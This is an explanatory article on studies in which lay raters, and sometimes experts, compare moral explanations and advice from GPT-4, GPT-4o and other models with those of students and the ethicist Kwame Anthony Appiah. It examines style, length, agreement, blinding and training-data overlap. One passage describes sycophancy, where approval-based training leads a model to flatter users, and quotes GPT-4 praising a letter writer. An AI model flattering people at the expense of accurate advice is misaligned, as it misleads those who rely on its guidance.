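# Do ethicists and lay raters disagree about the quality of AI moral responses?

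## What a rating of a moral response can show

A moral response is a text that answers a moral question with a verdict, an explanation, advice, or some mix of these. Since 2023, researchers have asked raters to compare moral responses written by people with those written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the raters have been lay raters, people without training in ethics whom researchers usually recruit online. They have often scored the models' responses as high as the human ones or higher, even when the human writer was a well-known ethicist (someone with professional training in moral philosophy or applied ethics). These results do not show whether ethicists would score the same texts differently, or whether either group's scores measure anything beyond what the raters happen to like. Most of the evidence concerns models released between 2023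 and 2025.

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) reprints a letter to "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers moral questions. The letter writer, a man of 44, has a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse of ten years, a doctor who works long hours, believes he is a consultant. His family has always advised him to keep quiet about the money, but the secret is getting hard to bear, and he asks whether he should tell his spouse.

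Suppose he receives two answers. The first reads, "Tell your spouse, and soon. You have misled them about your working life for fifteen years, and your family's advice does not change that." The second reads, "Trust is the foundation of a marriage, and it does you credit that this secret troubles you. Had your spouse known about the money, they might have chosen to work less. Find a quiet evening, explain why you kept it to yourself, and have faith in what the two of you have built."

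If sixty readers in a hundred prefer the second answer, it has the higher perceived quality, meaning that it seems better to the people who rate it. Moral quality is how good a response actually is: whether it addresses what matters, weighs it well and recommends something defensible. Here, the answer with the higher perceived quality may not have the higher moral quality. The man also writes that he has repeatedly assured his spouse that they need not work, since his income is secure, and that the spouse keeps working out of passion for the job. The claim that the spouse might have worked less therefore needs more support than the second answer gives it. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Terwiesch and Meincke tested in its March 2023 version, used much the same argument in its real reply to this letter and did not mention the assurances. This omission hardly ruins the advice, but a rater who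 missed it would probably score the reply higher than a rater who caught it, and the score alone would not show whether the rater had caught it.

Both invented answers give the same verdict (tell), so a preference between them has to concern the explanation or the advice. Studies differ in which of these they show raters. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used short explanations of why an act is or is not wrong. Few people would dispute the verdict on some of these acts, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint. Terwiesch and Meincke used advice and asked how useful it was. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked raters separately about the features of a case that a response picks out, the weight it gives them, the reasons it attaches, the conclusion it draws and the missing information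 it asks for. A model that explains well why robbery is wrong could still give a husband bad advice.

Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the study tested only whether raters found GPT-4's advice useful, not whether AI has moral capabilities, which he thinks it lacks. He and Meincke defend the measure on the ground that most dilemmas have no unique best solution. That is a fair reason not to mark answers against a key, but it doesn't show that all popular answers are equally good, and a dilemma with several defensible answers still has many bad ones.

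### The comparative Moral Turing Test

The rating studies have a precursor in philosophy, the Moral Turing Test. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000) adapted the game by restricting the conversation to morality. Because philosophers disagree about what morality requires, Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted a test that would "bypass disagreements about ethical standards" (quoted in Stahl, *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, 2004). If judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance would allow, the machine counts as a moral agent.

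They saw two difficulties with this test. A conversation tests only what a machine says, so they considered giving the judge paired descriptions of what a human and a machine had done, with identifying details removed. But a machine that always behaved better than people would then fail because its better behavior identified it. They therefore proposed the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral than the other instead of guessing the source. The machine passes if judges find its moral responses at least as good as the person's. Aharoni and colleagues, who believed that nobody had systematically run either test before, applied the comparative version to written explanations.

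The repair brings back the disagreement that the test was meant to bypass. A judge can try to spot the machine without holding any view about ethics, but a judge who has to say which response is more moral must use some standard, and will normally use their own. If ethicists and lay raters hold different standards, the same machine could pass with one panel and fail with the other.

Critics have mostly made a different objection, that a machine can pass by sounding good. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that every version of the test examines how well a machine applies moral words to actions, while morality is mainly about performing them. Someone can say, correctly, that helping people is good and never help anyone. They extend the objection to the version that uses descriptions of actions, because describing an action isn't performing it. The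 objection seems right against the claim that a machine that passes is a moral agent, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that the machine gives good advice. The man with the trust fund needs a text that will help him decide, and it matters little to him whether its author would have told the truth in his place.

A rater may be unable to tell good moral advice from advice that only sounds good. Aharoni and colleagues raise this worry about their own result. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", meaning speech that aims to persuade without regard for whether it is true, and warn that people may accept poor moral guidance from a model because it is convincing. Raters may also prefer a comfortable but mistaken response to one that is right but unwelcome, and averaging over many raters makes this problem worse for advice that divides them.

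### Rival explanations of a high rating

When raters prefer a model's response, the simplest explanation is that the response is better. This is plausible because most adults have long practice in judging advice. But there are at least four other explanations, and they can all be partly true at once.

Ratings may partly reflect a response's style and length. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the human passages 324, even though the researchers had capped the model's answers at 600. After participants learned that a computer had written half of the passages, 70% ticked length as a difference between the two kinds, and as many ticked word choice. Terwiesch and Meincke controlled length much better by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose to imitate and revising the prompt until the format matched. The model's replies averaged 323 words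 and Appiah's 343, so length can hardly explain their results, though fluency or warmth still could. Kilov and colleagues list style among their study's limitations and propose having a model rephrase the human responses, or humans rephrase the model's, before anyone rates them. Even this would not completely separate style from quality. As Aharoni and colleagues point out, people infer what a message means partly from its choice of words, and a clearer explanation is in one respect a better one.

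Raters may also rate a response more highly because they agree with it. Someone who thinks that spouses should share everything will like a reply that says so, and may then find it wise, fair and intelligent. Aharoni and colleagues asked about agreement as a separate item, which would allow a check, but they averaged it with nine others (virtue, trustworthiness, rationality and so on) into a single quality score because answers to the ten items tended to go together. One would expect that pattern whether raters agree with responses because the responses are good or think them good because they agree with them.

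A response may also rate well because it resembles familiar opinion, which a rater can find sensible without agreeing with it. According to Terwiesch, as Penn Today reports, Appiah himself attributed GPT-4's showing to its persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through broad training. Evidence from outside ethics makes this plausible. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found that participants considered intuitive recommendations more credible than counterintuitive ones, and that intuitiveness mattered more than whether the advice supposedly came from a nurse or an AI. Familiar opinion is often correct, and a model that reproduces it then gives good answers. But Kilov and colleagues note that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers in arithmetic would repeat their mistakes, including the common belief that division always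 makes a number smaller. To tell familiarity from quality, a researcher needs cases in which the familiar answer is wrong, and in ethics it is hard to get agreement on which cases those are.

The last explanation is that training on human approval shapes a model's answers before any rating study begins. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people chose. If those people liked length, reassurance or conventional views, the model will tend to supply them, and a rating study then shows its answers to people with similar tastes. The same training could also raise moral quality, to the extent that the people choosing could recognise it. Training on approval can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In a rating study, any flattery reaches the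 rater indirectly, because the model is answering the person who wrote the letter and has no information about the rater. But Terwiesch and Meincke asked raters to imagine that the dilemma was their own, so praise for the letter writer could flatter the rater too. In its reply about the trust fund, for example, GPT-4 tells the man that he is leaning into his honesty, "which I applaud".

### Blind ratings, scales and forced choices

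A rater's feelings about machines can also distort a score. A good remedy is blind rating, in which raters don't know whether a person or a model wrote the response. In one experiment from *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), which studied advice in general, every participant read the same ChatGPT-written advice. Those who believed that another online worker had written it rated it as more effective, more authentic and of higher quality than those who knew its source. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, report something similar for moral judgments. Their 230 participants preferred the models' assessments overall, but were less likely to agree with the ones they believed to be machine-made. These participants were guessing the source, so they may have disagreed with some assessments because they thought a machine had made them, or guessed that a machine had made them because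 they disagreed.

Studies that withhold the source of a response vary in how well they blind their raters. When Aharoni and colleagues asked their 286 participants who had written the passages, only seven named a non-human source. Terwiesch and Meincke also withheld the source, but judging by the comments they received, most of their MBA students and experts had figured out the design by the time they finished.

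The form of the question can also affect the result. On a scale, a rater gives each response a number, for instance from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). In a forced choice, the rater sees two responses and must pick one. Aharoni and colleagues used a softer version that allowed "no preference". In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the published version of the 2023 study, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) found no significant difference between GPT-4 and Appiah in usefulness ratings, but 57% of participants chose GPT-4's advice when they had to choose. These results are compatible because people use scales differently. One person's 5 may be another's 6, and this noise can hide a small difference that a direct comparison reveals. But a forced choice makes raters pick even when they find the two responses equally good, and then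 something as slight as a smoother opening sentence can decide which they choose.

Researchers often report forced choices as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one response to another. If a share *p* of raters prefers the model's response, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Terwiesch and Meincke's online raters chose GPT-4's advice 311 times out of 517, or about 60% of the time. That gives odds of about 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.41. An even split gives log-odds of 0, and a 40% preference gives about −0.41.

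Log-odds are useful when a study compares many sources. Kilov and colleagues compared six AI models and human respondents using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each source a number. The difference between two sources' numbers is the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. They set untrained human respondents at 0, so a model at 0.2 should win about 55% of its pairings with them, and a model at 0.4 about 60%. With some two thousand comparisons in an experiment, even gaps this small can be statistically significant, so it helps to convert a coefficient into a percentage to see how often raters prefer one source. Log-odds also don't measure how much better one response is. If every rater found the second answer to the trust-fund letter only slightly better, its log-odds would be infinite.

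### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"AI beats ethicist" could describe several different experiments. In the most common design, lay raters compare responses written by ethicists with responses written by a model. If they favor the model's, the result shows what lay raters prefer and how well ethicists write for lay people, but not which responses ethicists would have chosen, because ethicists did not rate them. Writing a moral response and judging one are different skills, and an ethicist might well prefer a model's response to a colleague's.

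Other researchers score models against rubrics that ethicists write. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one case, and a person or another language model decides which criteria a response meets. In the trust-fund case, one criterion might be that the response should take account of what the man has already told his spouse. The score measures how much of what the ethicists think important appears in the response. It includes no lay ratings, and even if lay raters in another study loved the same response, they might have loved it for features that no criterion mentions.

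An experiment directly tests whether ethicists and lay raters disagree only if both groups score the same responses. If 60% of lay raters and 40% of ethicists preferred the model's reply, the log-odds would be 0.41 and −0.41, and the disagreement would be the difference, about 0.81. Terwiesch and Meincke used this design, although their 18 experts were not strictly a panel of ethicists, since they included four pastors and a rabbi alongside 13 academics. A gap would not show which group was right, because philosophers dispute whether training in ethics makes moral judgment more reliable.

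## Lay raters compare GPT-4 with undergraduates

In the experiment that started this line of work, no ethicists wrote or rated the responses. Aharoni and colleagues collected short explanations of why an act is or is not wrong, half written by GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, and half by students in an introductory philosophy course. Members of the American public then chose between them. The researchers had preregistered predictions that participants would prefer GPT-4's passages while unaware that a machine had written any, and that the same people, once they knew, would do no better than chance at identifying the machine's passages. Participants did prefer GPT-4's passages, but they also identified them at a rate better than chance.

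### Ten transgressions and two sets of authors

The ten acts came from earlier psychological research on how people tell moral transgressions from conventional ones. Moral transgressions typically harm someone, and people judge them wrong even if authorities permit them. The five in the experiment were an armed robbery, a credit card charge, an assault on a pizza boy, the shooting of a dog and a fire. Conventional transgressions break a social norm without directly hurting anyone. The five used here included wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and, for a man, wearing a skirt to the office.

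Participants compared two explanations of why an act such as robbery is wrong. The cases were not hard, and nobody in the experiment gave or received advice. Press coverage obscured both points. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) described the result as what people prefer "when faced with moral dilemmas".

To get the human explanations, the researchers gave 68 students the ten scenarios and asked them to explain in a few sentences why each act is or is not wrong. Two trained raters then looked for the best answers. An answer had to be at least 150 characters long, address the question and mention at least one moral reason. The raters also scored how much they agreed with each answer and how good they thought it was, and a third rater broke ties.

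GPT-4 answered the same question. Its answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to be direct and stay within 600 characters, then kept the first answer it produced for each scenario. They corrected grammar in both sets of answers where necessary. They also cut phrases such as "in my opinion", because GPT-4 had opened almost every answer that way.

This procedure favors the students because it compares ten selected student passages with ten first drafts from GPT-4, but the advantage is smaller than it sounds. The students wrote only a few sentences of opinion, and the raters who selected the passages did so partly based on whether they agreed with them. The human passages are therefore strong examples of quick undergraduate answers, but well short of the best case a person could make.

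### Why the abstract gives 299 participants

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and matched the sample to the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who consented, 299 completed the survey, which is the number given in the paper's abstract. The researchers then excluded 13 who failed a check: one got the colors of the American flag wrong, one ignored an instruction to select "slightly", and 11 could not say what had happened in a scenario they had just read. All the results are based on the remaining 286 people. About half had at least a bachelor's degree, and most had little recent experience of talking to a chatbot.

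### What participants preferred

Participants saw each pair of passages side by side and answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which writer was more virtuous. For each question they could pick either passage or state no preference. A participant's score on a question is the number of pairs in which they picked GPT-4 minus the number in which they picked the student, so it runs from −10 to 10. (The researchers used the opposite sign.) Two questions are reverse-scored, so a higher score means GPT-4 seemed less emotional or less biased.

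| Quality | Mean score for GPT-4 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 3 |
| More rational | 2.40 | 2 |
| Participant agrees more | 2.10 | 2 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 1 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 1 |
| Fairer | 1.12 | 1 |
| Better person | 1.08 | 1 |
| Less emotional | 0.34 | 0 |
| Less biased | 0.21 | 0 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | 0 |

The first seven differences are statistically significant, but the last three are not after correction for ten tests. The abstract's claim that participants rated GPT-4 higher on "almost all dimensions" is a generous description of these results.

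The scores for intelligence and rationality are the highest, and those for compassion and emotion are close to zero. Aharoni and colleagues compare this pattern to psychopaths, who in a phrase from the clinical literature "know the words but not the music". The comparison seems strained, because participants found GPT-4 exactly as compassionate as the students, and nobody would take that as evidence that the students are psychopaths. The overall quality score also has a moral view built into it, because an unemotional explanation counts as a better one. Someone who thinks anger is a fitting response to armed robbery might give the more emotional explanation the higher score.

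Averaged over the ten questions, the median participant's score was 1.4. A participant with that score who never chose "no preference" would have picked GPT-4 in about 5.7 pairs out of ten and the student in 4.3. One with the same score who often abstained would have favored GPT-4 more heavily in the choices they did make. The researchers call the effect large, with *r* = 0.64. This figure, the test statistic divided by the square root of the sample size, mostly reflects how consistently participants leaned toward GPT-4, not how far the typical participant leaned.

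GPT-4 also did better on the moral transgressions than on the conventional ones, with median scores of 0.9 and 0.4 out of a possible 5. The researchers suggest that its justifications of the moral verdicts may have been more impartial and nuanced than the students'. Another possibility is that the verdict mattered less for the moral transgressions. Hardly anyone defends armed robbery, so two passages about it will usually differ only in their reasons and wording. But passages about whether it is wrong for a man to wear a skirt can give different verdicts, and participants may simply have picked the one they agreed with.

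### Guessing the source

After the quality questions, participants guessed whether the passages were by high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students, or another source they could name. More than half (153 people) chose undergraduates. Most participants therefore seem to have taken GPT-4's passages for student work, and the blinding worked very well.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and showed all the pairs again. Participants identified the chatbot's passage about 71% of the time, and 80% of them were right on more than half of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 82% for the pair about the man who tried on a shirt in a store to 58% for the pair about the fire, the only one on which the group did not clearly beat chance. Accuracy did not reliably vary with age, education, conservatism or chatbot use.

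From a list of possible differences between the two kinds of passage, participants ticked word choice and length most often, followed by emotionality (58%), rationality (48%), variety of reasons and clarity (about 40% each), and grammar (37%). The researchers had already corrected the grammar of both sets, which is a reason to be cautious about all of these answers. Participants also explained each guess in their own words. Two coders sorted these comments into themes but agreed reasonably well on only one, that the computer's passages were more rational and less emotional. About 68% of participants mentioned this at least once.

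These answers describe how participants recognized the machine's passages once they knew it had written some of them. They do not show why the same participants had preferred those passages earlier. A participant could notice that a passage was longer without preferring it for that reason.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's explanations because they were better than a person's would be. One of their results is weak evidence against this. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger on the moral transgressions, but participants were slightly better at identifying its explanations on the conventional ones (73% compared with 70%). If quality were the main clue, we would expect the reverse. A recognizable writing style, present in every passage regardless of quality, would explain the guesses at least as well.

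Participants also said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though many of them had just preferred a chatbot's moral explanations to a person's.

### The two explanations of the robbery

In the robbery scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student first writes that the robber "hurt an innocent man", and did so "whether or not he pulled the trigger", then condemns the robber for robbing "a hard-working person" to feed an addiction.

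GPT-4 begins with a principle, writing that the robber's threat violates the passerby's "right to safety and personal autonomy". It too then discusses the drugs, and concludes that the robber's plan for the money "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm".

The two explanations reach the same verdict and have much the same structure. Both start with what the robber did to the victim and end with what he wanted the money for. Both also add to the scenario, which does not establish that any money changed hands or that the man is an addict, and the student adds that the victim works hard. GPT-4's explanation is better at identifying the kind of wrong, a violation of someone's rights, while the student's mentions only hurt. The student's is better at recognizing that being held at gunpoint harms a person even if nobody fires. GPT-4's second point is also slightly confused because it treats the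 man's intention as adding to the consequences of his act, when any such consequences would come from his buying the drugs.

An ethics teacher might give these two answers similar grades, but their styles are very different. GPT-4 uses phrases like "additionally", "further contributes" and "negative consequences", while the student writes more or less as people talk. GPT-4's passage is also longer (around 350 characters against 260), though the extra length adds no reasons. Participants who found GPT-4 more intelligent here could have been responding to the idea of a right, to the vocabulary, or to both, and their choices don't show which.

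### How much could style explain?

In November 2025, *Scientific Reports*, which had published the experiment, printed a reply titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). The title states the reply's conclusion that style causes the perceived superiority, which goes further than observing that GPT-4's passages have a style of their own. The abstract describes the original experiment and its results but gives no measure of how much style contributes, so the title alone does not settle the matter.

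The original numbers allow a rough estimate of how much style would have to influence participants to explain their preference for GPT-4. Each time a choice moves from GPT-4 to the student, the participant's score falls by two. Participants make ten choices on each question, so the overall median score of 1.4 would fall to zero if 0.7 of a choice moved. Style would therefore account for the entire overall preference if it led participants to choose GPT-4 in about one choice in fourteen. On intelligence, where the median is 3, the figure is about one in seven. Style could easily have that much influence, especially when both passages condemn the same robbery for similar reasons and participants have little else to separate them.

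Length alone is a weaker explanation for the preference. The average difference was 81 characters, perhaps a dozen words. GPT-4 also did not have the longer text in every pair, since the longest student passage, at 560 characters, was longer than anything it produced. If participants simply rewarded length, GPT-4 should also have gained something on compassion, and it gained nothing. Wording fits the pattern better, since formal vocabulary plausibly makes a writer seem clever and logical without making them seem kind. But giving more principled reasons, which is a matter of content, would fit it too. Length therefore probably explains a small part of the preference, and style in the broad sense could explain anything from a little to all of it.

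An experiment with two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, provides some evidence that length has little direct effect. In *A moral Turing test*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 30 people and both models respond to 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. Another 153 people then guessed whether a person or a machine had written each response and reported whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. Length, typos and words such as "I" predicted these guesses but were not in themselves associated with agreement. Garcia and colleagues conclude that such features affect agreement through beliefs about the source, so people agree less with responses that look machine-made because they think a machine wrote them.

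If the same holds for GPT-4's explanations, their length can't have helped them much, because almost none of the participants suspected a machine while they were rating. But this inference is uncertain, partly because participants who are trying to spot a machine read differently from those who aren't. Agreement is also narrower than quality. Someone who thinks robbery is wrong will agree with a clumsy explanation of why it is wrong as readily as with a polished one, but may still find the polished one more intelligent.

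The same experiment gives reason to doubt that a model's prose raises agreement equally in every kind of scenario. Participants agreed more with the human responses in scenarios without moral stakes. They agreed more with the models' responses in what the researchers call personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The preference for the models' responses was significant only for davinci-003. That model was less likely than people to endorse the sacrifice in these dilemmas, so participants may have preferred its verdicts rather than its prose.

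Tone does seem to affect trustworthiness, one of the qualities on which GPT-4 beat the students. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a researcher named Zhang concludes that the style of a chatbot responding to moral dilemmas has to suit the situation, including how much is at stake, and that neither the warmest nor the most professional-sounding chatbot is necessarily the most trusted. This bears only indirectly on GPT-4 and the students, since people there knew they were judging a chatbot. It does suggest that a formal tone may have suited a response about an armed robbery better than one about a T-shirt at a funeral, which would be another explanation for GPT-4's larger lead on the moral transgressions.

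A direct test would keep the reasons fixed and change the words, along the lines Kilov and colleagues propose. One could rewrite the student's explanation of the robbery in roughly GPT-4's style: "This act is wrong because it inflicts serious harm on an innocent person. Even if the man never fires, the experience of being held at gunpoint affects the victim profoundly. Furthermore, his motive, to sustain an addiction with another person's earnings, was wrong from the outset." If raters then chose this version about as often as GPT-4's passage, GPT-4's reasons would explain little of the original preference. If they still favored GPT-4 by as much as before, style would be a poor explanation. One could also shorten GPT-4's passages and add typos, as Garcia and colleagues did to "humanize" some model responses.

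Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match the passages more closely because they wanted GPT-4 to write as it normally does for users. That choice is reasonable for predicting how people will judge a chatbot's moral explanations, since users ordinarily see the style and the reasons together. But it leaves open whether GPT-4's reasons were any better than the undergraduates'.

The comparison with students also limits the result. Even if participants preferred GPT-4 entirely for its reasons, they preferred them to those of undergraduates in an introductory course, who may never have had to explain why robbery is wrong. The researchers propose a harder test, with more complex topics and with passages from people trained in ethics, such as graduate students or faculty in philosophy. A trained writer would be more likely to name the right that a robber violates, and would probably write in a style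 closer to GPT-4's, so the gaps in reasons and style would both narrow.

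## Lay raters compare GPT-4o with a newspaper ethicist

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared AI advice with an expert's rather than with undergraduates'. American lay raters scored Kwame Anthony Appiah's published replies to 50 letters in "The Ethicist" and advice on the same letters from GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model when the preprint appeared in 2024. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher. The paper also reports an earlier study that compared an older model with ordinary people.

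### GPT-3.5-turbo and a sample of Americans

In that first study, 501 US adults rated explanations of moral judgments, some written by GPT-3.5-turbo and the others by a representative sample of Americans. *ChatGPT is Better than Humans in Moral Reasoning* (Pedamallu, 2024) reports that the 81 scenarios came from previously published papers and that the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step. Each rater scored four explanations on scales from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing that a model had written one of them.

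The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the raters found GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the human ones. They also agreed with the model's judgments more often, so part of its lead may have come from more popular verdicts rather than better explanations. The human explanations were written by members of the public answering a survey, who had no particular reason to write well.

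### GPT-4o and Appiah

Appiah is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who has written several books on ethics, so a lack of training or writing practice can't explain a low score for him. In the second study, 900 people rated the advice. They scored GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

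Press accounts disagree about whether the models' responses were more nuanced than Appiah's. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* says they were "even" more nuanced. The published abstract supports The Decoder's version, since it lists the other four qualities but not nuance. The confusion may come from the first study, in which, according to Pedamallu, GPT-3.5-turbo beat the public on nuance.

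The result on nuance is interesting because one would expect a philosopher to add nuance. A moral dilemma usually has arguments on each side, and Appiah is known for setting them out carefully. The scores could mean that GPT-4o does this equally well, or that raters without training can't reliably tell a response that draws a useful distinction from one that merely mentions several considerations.

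GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. The Decoder reports that this could explain part of GPT-4o's lead but was not the only factor.

Participants in both studies often identified the machine's text, according to The Decoder, which gives no figure. If raters in the first study had to pick one explanation out of four, as Pedamallu's description suggests, random guesses would be right a quarter of the time, so a group could do much better than chance and still be wrong more often than right. The raters guessed after scoring the texts, so their guesses don't show that anybody suspected a machine while scoring. If some did, the suspicion probably lowered GPT-4o's scores, since participants in the study by Garcia and colleagues agreed less with assessments they thought were machine-made.

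### ChatGPT and ten advice columns

*ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar result, with more columnists but less focus on ethics. The researchers drew five questions at random from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. They put the 50 questions to GPT-4 on June 14, 2023, without telling it to be empathetic, and kept its first answer to each. Each of 404 people recruited online then saw one question with both answers, unlabelled, and said which was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall. ChatGPT’s answers did better on all five measures.

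ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words to the columnists' 142. So Howe and colleagues ran a second survey with 401 new participants, in which they told the model to stay under the length of the columnist's answer. Its answers then averaged 143 words to the columnists' 142, and it won on all five questions again. The published test statistics imply that about 73% of participants thought ChatGPT's answer was better, 77% thought it more complete and 69% thought it more empathetic. GPT-4 had a much smaller lead over Appiah in Terwiesch and Meincke's study, where online raters chose its advice about 60% of the time.

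This doesn't show a bigger win over ethicists. With about eight participants per question, only about 40 people in each survey judged a reply from The Ethicist. The other nine columns cover manners, families, offices and other topics, and none of the five questions asked whether the advice was morally right.

Howe's participants could not tell which answer was ChatGPT's. They identified it 54% of the time in the first survey and 49% in the second, and guessing would have given 50%. Yet 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would rather have a person answer a question of their own. Howe and colleagues point out that nobody had told the participants which answer was ChatGPT's, and that they might have been more willing to consult it if they had known they had just preferred its answer.

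### Could GPT-4o have read the answers?

Appiah's replies were on the newspaper's website before the experiment, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the letters and replies. Meincke and colleagues raise this problem, called training-data overlap, against Dillion's study. GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, is later than the publication of at least some of the sampled columns. The columns are also easy to collect in bulk. *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (2022) uses 1,295 letters and replies gathered from the *Times* website. Neither fact proves that GPT-4o learned from any particular reply.

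Overlap could help a model beat Appiah, even though GPT-4o would only tie with him if it merely repeated his reply. Suppose a woman asks whether she may sell her late mother's house, and Appiah notices that the hard question is what she owes a brother whom the letter mentions once. A model that had learned from this reply could raise the brother too, and do so more warmly. Raters might then reasonably prefer the friendlier of two texts with the same insight. They could be right about those two texts, but their ratings might still be little evidence of how the model would handle a letter that Appiah had not yet answered.

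Christian Terwiesch said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that GPT-4 had read many of Appiah's earlier columns and, "by looking over his shoulder", had learned to pretend to be him. A philosophy student might also study old columns before writing new ones, and nobody would call that cheating. Training on Appiah's columns is a problem only if they include his replies to the letters in the test.

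There is fairly good evidence that overlap does not explain the whole preference. Meincke and colleagues used only letters published after GPT-4's release, and their online raters still preferred the model's advice. Their study tested a different model and asked raters to judge usefulness, so the result doesn't carry over exactly, but it shows that lay raters can prefer a model's advice even when the model wasn't trained on the replies.

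*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) adds a smaller piece of evidence from outside ethics. In its main experiment, raters preferred GPT-4o's replies to highly rated Reddit comments on 50 requests for advice. To check for overlap with GPT-4o's training data, the researchers repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025, well after the training window. Three of the paper's co-authors did the rating, and they also preferred GPT-4o's replies. Because the raters were co-authors and the posts concerned self-discipline, this check supports the general point but doesn't settle anything about Appiah.

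Dividing the 50 letters in Dillion's study by date would directly test whether overlap with GPT-4o's training data affected the result. If GPT-4o's lead were as large on letters published after its training cutoff as on earlier ones, overlap would hardly matter. Howe's study needs the same check, since its questions date from November 2019 to June 2023, a period mostly before GPT-4's release.

### From a higher rating to an ethicist's expertise

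The preprint of Dillion's study had the title *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?* and a subtitle according to which GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist at giving moral guidance. It also stated, in a sentence quoted in Scientific American, that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title replaces "outperforms" with "rivals" and describes the expertise as "perceived". The published abstract, reprinted on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025), concludes that people may increasingly *view* the models' output as a viable source of moral expertise and might see the models as complements to human experts. Ratings by 900 people are good evidence of how people view that output, so the new wording answers much of the criticism that follows.

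Later descriptions of the research are not always as cautious. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the word "perceived" but cites the study for a comparison with "professional ethicists", although the study included only one. Nine hundred raters can establish fairly precisely how Americans see Appiah's column beside GPT-4o's advice, but more raters would still leave a sample of one ethicist. Howe was also less cautious about his own study when writing for a general audience. The paper's title describes ChatGPT's advice as "perceived as better", but in *Move over, agony aunt* (2023), Howe writes that the findings suggest later versions of ChatGPT "give better personal advice".

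Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims made for AI, thinks it is wrongheaded to assume that the average judgment of casual crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's. He told Scientific American that an evaluator who reads quickly might struggle, for legitimate reasons, to accept an answer to which Appiah had given "long and earnest thought". Meincke and colleagues also warn that lay raters might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning.

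A reply with such a flaw could still be chosen more often than Appiah's. Suppose that a model's reply omits something important, that one rater in ten notices, and that nine in ten of those who notice choose Appiah's reply. If the other raters choose the model's reply 60% of the time because they like its prose, it gets 55% of all the choices.

This is only a possibility, and some evidence points the other way. In a blind comparison in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated GPT-4's psychological advice as comparable or even superior to that of the experts in a Swedish newspaper's advice column. The clinicians could not tell the sources apart, but they gave better ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. So trained judges can also rate a model highly, at least where the advice is psychological. Marcus's objection is also limited,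 because Appiah's long thought is a reason to expect a good answer but doesn't guarantee one, and a letter writer who can't follow the answer gets little benefit from the thought behind it.

The format also makes the comparison less fair to Appiah. An advice column has to entertain as well as help, and most of its readers don't have the letter writer's problem, so he may spend a paragraph on a general question that the letter raises. GPT-4o only had to answer the letter. Raters who are asked whether advice is moral or trustworthy have no reason to give Appiah credit for the extra work, although the need to interest readers may also have made his prose more attractive. It would be fairer to ask him to write for the test, with the raters' questions in front of him.

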